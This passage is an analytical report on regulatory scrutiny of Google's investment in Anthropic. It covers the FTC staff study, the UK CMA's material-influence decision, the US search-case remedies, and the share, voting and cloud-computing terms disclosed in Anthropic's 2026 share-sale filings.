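Steidler of the Lexington Institute, a US think tank, criticized the FTC more bluntly. In *FTC Investigates AI Collusion*, he wrote that the agency had investigated possible harm to AI competition and "found nothing". He compared Khan to a prosecutor who gets an indictment onto the front page while the acquittal is buried. As signs of healthy competition, he cited Google's push for 500 million Gemini users by the end of 2025 and $178 billion of venture funding for US companies in 2024.

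Steidler is right that the study found "nothing" if that means no violation, but staff had not set out to decide whether there was one. The FTC can conduct a 6(b) study without suspecting an offence, and it said at the launch that findings from such orders can help inform its future actions. The report did not acquit the companies, because no specific charges had been brought or tried. The study did produce new facts about the contracts. Steidler's criticism is stronger when applied to Khan's promise that the study would shed light on whether the partnerships risked undermining fair competition, because staff identified possible risks without estimating how likely or serious they were.

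His evidence of competition is also inconclusive. He describes the $178 billion as funding for US companies in general, and an AI startup with plenty of money may still have to rent its chips from Google, Amazon or Microsoft. Gemini's growth shows that Google competes hard with OpenAI, but it also means that Anthropic was relying on an increasingly serious competitor for its computing power.

Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025) accepts that staff's caveats limit the report's use as the basis for a case, but reads the Republican commissioners' statements as a sign that the new leadership would look closely at large technology companies. White & Case's *Eyes on AI* likewise treats the partial dissent as an early indication of the new FTC's approach. Both rely more on what Ferguson and Holyoak wrote about the industry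 than on anything staff proved.

In a blog post on the day of the report's release, FTC staff listed six questions for future study. Three cover the advantage of owning large datasets, the costs of switching chips beyond rewriting software, and the effects of egress fees, committed spending and cloud credits. The fourth is whether improvements made for AI could also benefit a provider's other cloud services. The last two, which apply most directly to Google and Anthropic, are how a cloud provider shares information among its AI, investment and cloud teams, and how it might steer customers towards its own models and away from its partner's.

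## What later reviews and filings showed about the deal

While FTC staff were still collecting answers, Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), was examining whether Google had gained influence over Anthropic. According to the timetable in the CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024), the regulator invited comments on July 30, 2024, opened its inquiry on October 24 and closed it on November 19. It published its reasons on December 24, just over three weeks before the FTC released its staff report. The CMA blacked out many of the figures, but it was describing only one partnership, so it could link Google to terms that the FTC report attributed only to "at least one" partnership.

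### The UK decision

The CMA can review only deals that create what UK law calls a relevant merger situation. Two businesses must have "ceased to be distinct", meaning that they have come under common ownership or control. Under the rules in force at the time, the target also had to have more than £70 million of UK turnover, or the two companies together had to meet a test based on their share of supply in the UK. A four-month time limit also applies to completed deals.

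The lowest level of control that counts in this sense is "material influence", the ability to affect how the target runs its business, including its strategy and commercial goals. An investor can have this without a majority of votes. It might come from a blocking vote, a seat on the board, a supply contract that the target cannot do without, or a loan that the investor could threaten to withdraw. The test therefore covers much of what the FTC asked about in Specification 2 of its order.

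The Competition and Markets Authority's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) concluded that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google's shares carried no votes, its notes could convert only into more non-voting shares, and it had no right to a board seat. Anthropic also appeared to have arranged its business so that it did not depend on one supplier. It bought computing power from Amazon as well as Google, sold Claude directly and through Amazon's cloud, and kept raising money from other investors. None of the agreements required Anthropic to get Google's consent before acting. Officials also read many internal documents and found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests when it set its commercial policy.

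Google had a right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, under a side letter that the companies first signed in October 2022 and last revised in August 2024. The CMA accepted that such a right could in principle contribute to influence, but gave it little weight because other investors held the same or similar rights and might want different things from Anthropic. The public version of the CMA's decision redacts the text of two more rights from the side letter and a whole paragraph of the reasoning on shareholder influence, so outsiders can't tell whether the consultation right was the strongest one Google had.

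The side letter's date was new information and showed that Google had secured rights over Anthropic four months before the partnership became public, within the period that Specification 4 covered. The CMA learned of these rights only in April 2024, during a separate inquiry into Amazon and Anthropic. The FTC should have received the letter directly, since Specification 1 explicitly required side letters.

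The type of shares also matters in US merger review, because the duty to report large purchases generally applies to voting shares. If Google's notes converted only into non-voting shares, even the conversion might not have had to be reported to the FTC.

The CMA decided only that it had no power to review the partnership "in its current form". It did not examine whether the partnership harmed competition, and some of the harms that worried FTC staff do not depend on Google having influence over Anthropic. For example, Google could favour Anthropic when rationing chips without having any say over Claude. The CMA also found a great deal of contact between the two companies, but was somewhat reassured that it was mostly technical. That is reasonable when judging who controls Anthropic, but technical contact is also the first place to look for evidence that Google learns things that would help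 Gemini.

### The Anthropic stake in the Google search case

On November 20, 2024, the day after the CMA closed its inquiry, the Justice Department and a group of states proposed that a US court make Google sell its AI investments, which would have included its shares in Anthropic. They had won a monopoly case against Google over online search that August. Chatbots answer many of the questions that people would otherwise type into a search engine, so the plaintiffs treated AI developers as possible future rivals to Google's main business.

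The plaintiffs withdrew that request on March 7, 2025, saying that a ban on AI investments could have unintended consequences in a fast-changing field. They asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments, which would not affect shares Google already owned.

Judge Amit Mehta therefore had no request to order a sale of the Anthropic stake when he ruled on remedies in September 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) explains that he refused to order a sale of the Chrome browser or a conditional sale of the Android operating system, and restricted Google's conduct instead. The restrictions include a ban on exclusive contracts, like the distribution agreements Google had used to maintain its monopolies illegally, according to his later *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). He entered the final judgment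 on December 5, and its remedies last six years, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*. The judgment left Google free to keep its Anthropic shares and to buy more, which it did within four months.

Court filings also showed the size of Google's stake in Anthropic, which the CMA had redacted and FTC staff had not given. Citing the filings, the *New York Times* reported in March 2025 that Google, a competitor of Anthropic, owned 14% of the company and could own no more than 15% under the deal. It also reported that Google had agreed to invest another $750 million in September 2025 through convertible debt.

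### Google's investments and computing contracts in 2026

Google's next investment was more than ten times as large. Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026), citing Anthropic's share-sale filing, reported that Google bought about $10.0 billion of non-voting preferred shares under an agreement signed in March 2026. Anthropic disclosed the investment on April 24. Bloomberg Law's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) put the valuation at $350 billion and reported that Google would invest another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets. Five weeks later, a new funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Amazon, also a cloud provider, had bought about $5.0 billion of the same shares in April, before that increase.

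Anthropic went public in November. On November 20, it announced that it had closed the offering at $83 a share, along with a private sale of about $26.0 billion in non-voting shares to Google and six other companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom (Anthropic, 2026). Google bought $10.0 billion of the non-voting shares. According to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which used the final prospectus, Google received 120,481,927 shares, bringing its total to 1,774,959,745, or 13.4% of the company. The underwriters then used their right to buy extra shares, which diluted Google's stake to about 13.3%.

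At the offering price, those shares were worth roughly $147 billion. Google's percentage was slightly lower than in early 2025 because other investors had put in so much money at the same time. An extra dollar of profit at Anthropic is worth about 13 cents to Google, compared with ten cents in 2023, so Google's incentive per dollar has hardly changed, but the total value of its holding has. Executives who decide which customers get scarce TPUs now also oversee a holding worth more than most listed companies.

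The computing contracts grew even faster. After the October 2025 agreement for up to one million TPUs, Anthropic signed another with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of next-generation TPU capacity, due to start running in 2027, according to *Anthropic multi-gigawatt compute transaction*, by its lawyers at Davis Polk. It also signed a cloud-hosting contract with Google in March 2026, the same month as the share purchase, and the companies kept amending it through October. In its first filing, Anthropic put its minimum spending under this contract at about $114.5 billion. In the amended filing a week later, it reported at least $121.3 billion for April 2026 to July 2033, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

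Anthropic must pay the minimum even if it doesn't use the capacity, subject to certain adjustments. Zinner adds that Anthropic can leave the contract only if Google seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. The equivalent terms of the reported $3 billion commitment from 2023 never became public.

These figures give at least a rough idea of how much the commitment restricts Anthropic. Spread evenly, Google's minimum comes to about $16.5 billion a year. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $39 billion a year at that pace, so Google's minimum would account for about two-fifths of it. Sean puts the combined minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft at about $34 billion a year, which is nearly nine-tenths. If Anthropic's needs stopped growing, little business would be left for a fourth cloud provider. But the quarterly cost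 had risen by 77% in three months, and if it keeps rising at anything like that rate, the minimums will soon cover only a small part of what Anthropic buys. Spreading the minimums evenly is also a simplification, since the payments may well be larger in later years.

Beyond the hosting contract, Anthropic has promised to buy more TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. It leaves this estimate out of its table of contractual commitments because the amount depends on delivery, deployment and price. Zinner notes that Google is only one of the providers of that capacity. In January 2025, FTC staff wrote that developers had to rent TPUs through Google's cloud. If several companies now supply them, Anthropic could in principle leave Google's cloud without abandoning the software it wrote for Google's chips. As the chips' designer, Google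 would presumably still earn money from them.

Circular spending can also account for a smaller share of Anthropic's commitment at this scale. In 2023, Anthropic's reported commitment to Google exceeded Google's promised investment by less than a fifth. The 2026 minimum commitment is about six times the $20 billion Google paid for shares that year, so most of the money for Google's cloud must come from Anthropic's customers and other investors.

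### Votes, conditions and redactions in the share-sale filing

Companies that sell shares to the public in the US must first file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, describes a class of shares, Class N, held mostly by "strategic business partners". Class N shares have the same economic rights as the Class A shares sold to the public, but no vote except where the law requires one. If Google sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally convert to Class A shares, which the buyer can vote. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, has the same wording.

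Even with voting rights, Google would have struggled to control Anthropic. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic chooses a majority of the directors.

The agreements cap Google's ownership at 14.99%, in line with the 15% in the court papers. But Zinner reports that Google can waive the cap, so it seems to serve Google's purposes more than it protects Anthropic. If the cap prevents some of Google's money from converting into shares, Anthropic keeps that money as an interest-free loan.

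*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic's filing defines principal shareholders and related parties by their voting shares, so its dealings with Google, which has no votes, fall outside the sections that would normally gather such relationships in one place. Alphabet's 2026 securities filings mention large gains and a $20.0 billion commitment involving "a private company" but never name Anthropic.

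That $20.0 billion is one of two conflicting figures for what Google still had to invest before the offering. Zinner found in the S-1 that Anthropic could request up to $20 billion in further financing until December 2030. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) gave the figure as $30 billion, the same amount as in the April announcement, and wrote that Google can tie it to revenue targets. Neither Zinner nor Rijo explained the difference.

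Google had an option to buy up to $10 billion of Class N shares at the offering price, and any purchase also reduced the remaining financing by the same amount, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). Google used the whole option in November. The purchase therefore partly fulfilled an earlier commitment, and Anthropic can still call on either $10 billion or $20 billion, depending on which starting figure is right.

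The conditions on this money are the best public evidence so far on whether Google treats investment and computing as parts of a single deal. Anthropic can draw on the financing only if it meets revenue targets, which it says it has exceeded in the past, and conditions under certain computing agreements with third parties. Google may postpone the part tied to revenue. A Google Cloud vice-president described the company's investments and cloud contracts as separate in 2023, but by 2026 Google had written conditions about computing into the investment itself. These conditions do not prove that Google required Anthropic to spend money on Google's own cloud in return for funding, because they concern agreements with other companies.

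Redactions in the published contracts make that point hard to settle. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with the S-1, including its financing agreements with Google. According to Rijo, it withheld the revenue targets behind Google's funding, the prices of groups of chips, and several of the prices at which notes convert into shares. Securities rules allow companies to redact information that they keep confidential and consider immaterial to investors. A competition authority would want all three withheld items. Hard revenue targets would give Google some hold over a company that needs the cash, while easy ones would make Google's money nearly unconditional. Anthropic has published a description of its largest known obligation to Google, for cloud hosting, but Rijo's inventory of the exhibits does not include the contract.

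Anthropic disclosed that customers who bought Claude through cloud providers' marketplaces brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, down from 48% a year earlier, and that it pays each provider a fee, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). The available figures do not separate Google's share from Amazon's and Microsoft's. Because so much of Anthropic's revenue comes through these marketplaces, a provider's ability to steer customers towards its own models would matter to the company. FTC staff listed that ability as a subject for future study.

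| Term | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's investment | $2.55 billion promised, from press reports | $20 billion paid during the year, with more available on conditions |
| Google's stake | About a tenth, from press reports | About 13.3% after the offering |
| Votes | None | None, except where the law requires |
| Conditions on further money | Not public | Revenue targets and computing agreements, with the targets blacked out |
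| Minimum spending on Google's cloud | At least $3 billion, from press reports | At least $121.3 billion |
| Length of that commitment | Not public | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Source of TPUs | Google's cloud | Google and other providers, for capacity due from 2028 |

### The FTC after January 2025

Ferguson had written that the FTC must make sure large technology companies do not control AI innovators. As of early December 2026, no FTC investigation, follow-up order or lawsuit over Google's deal with Anthropic had become public during his time as chairman or since the staff report came out. The agency sent Alphabet another 6(b) order in September 2025, but it was for a study of companion chatbots and their effects on children.

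The FTC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so it could be investigating the deal without the public knowing. It would need new evidence, because Alphabet finished answering the 2024 order about eighteen months before it signed the hosting contract and the share purchase that now make up most of the deal. Its answers could contain very little about either.
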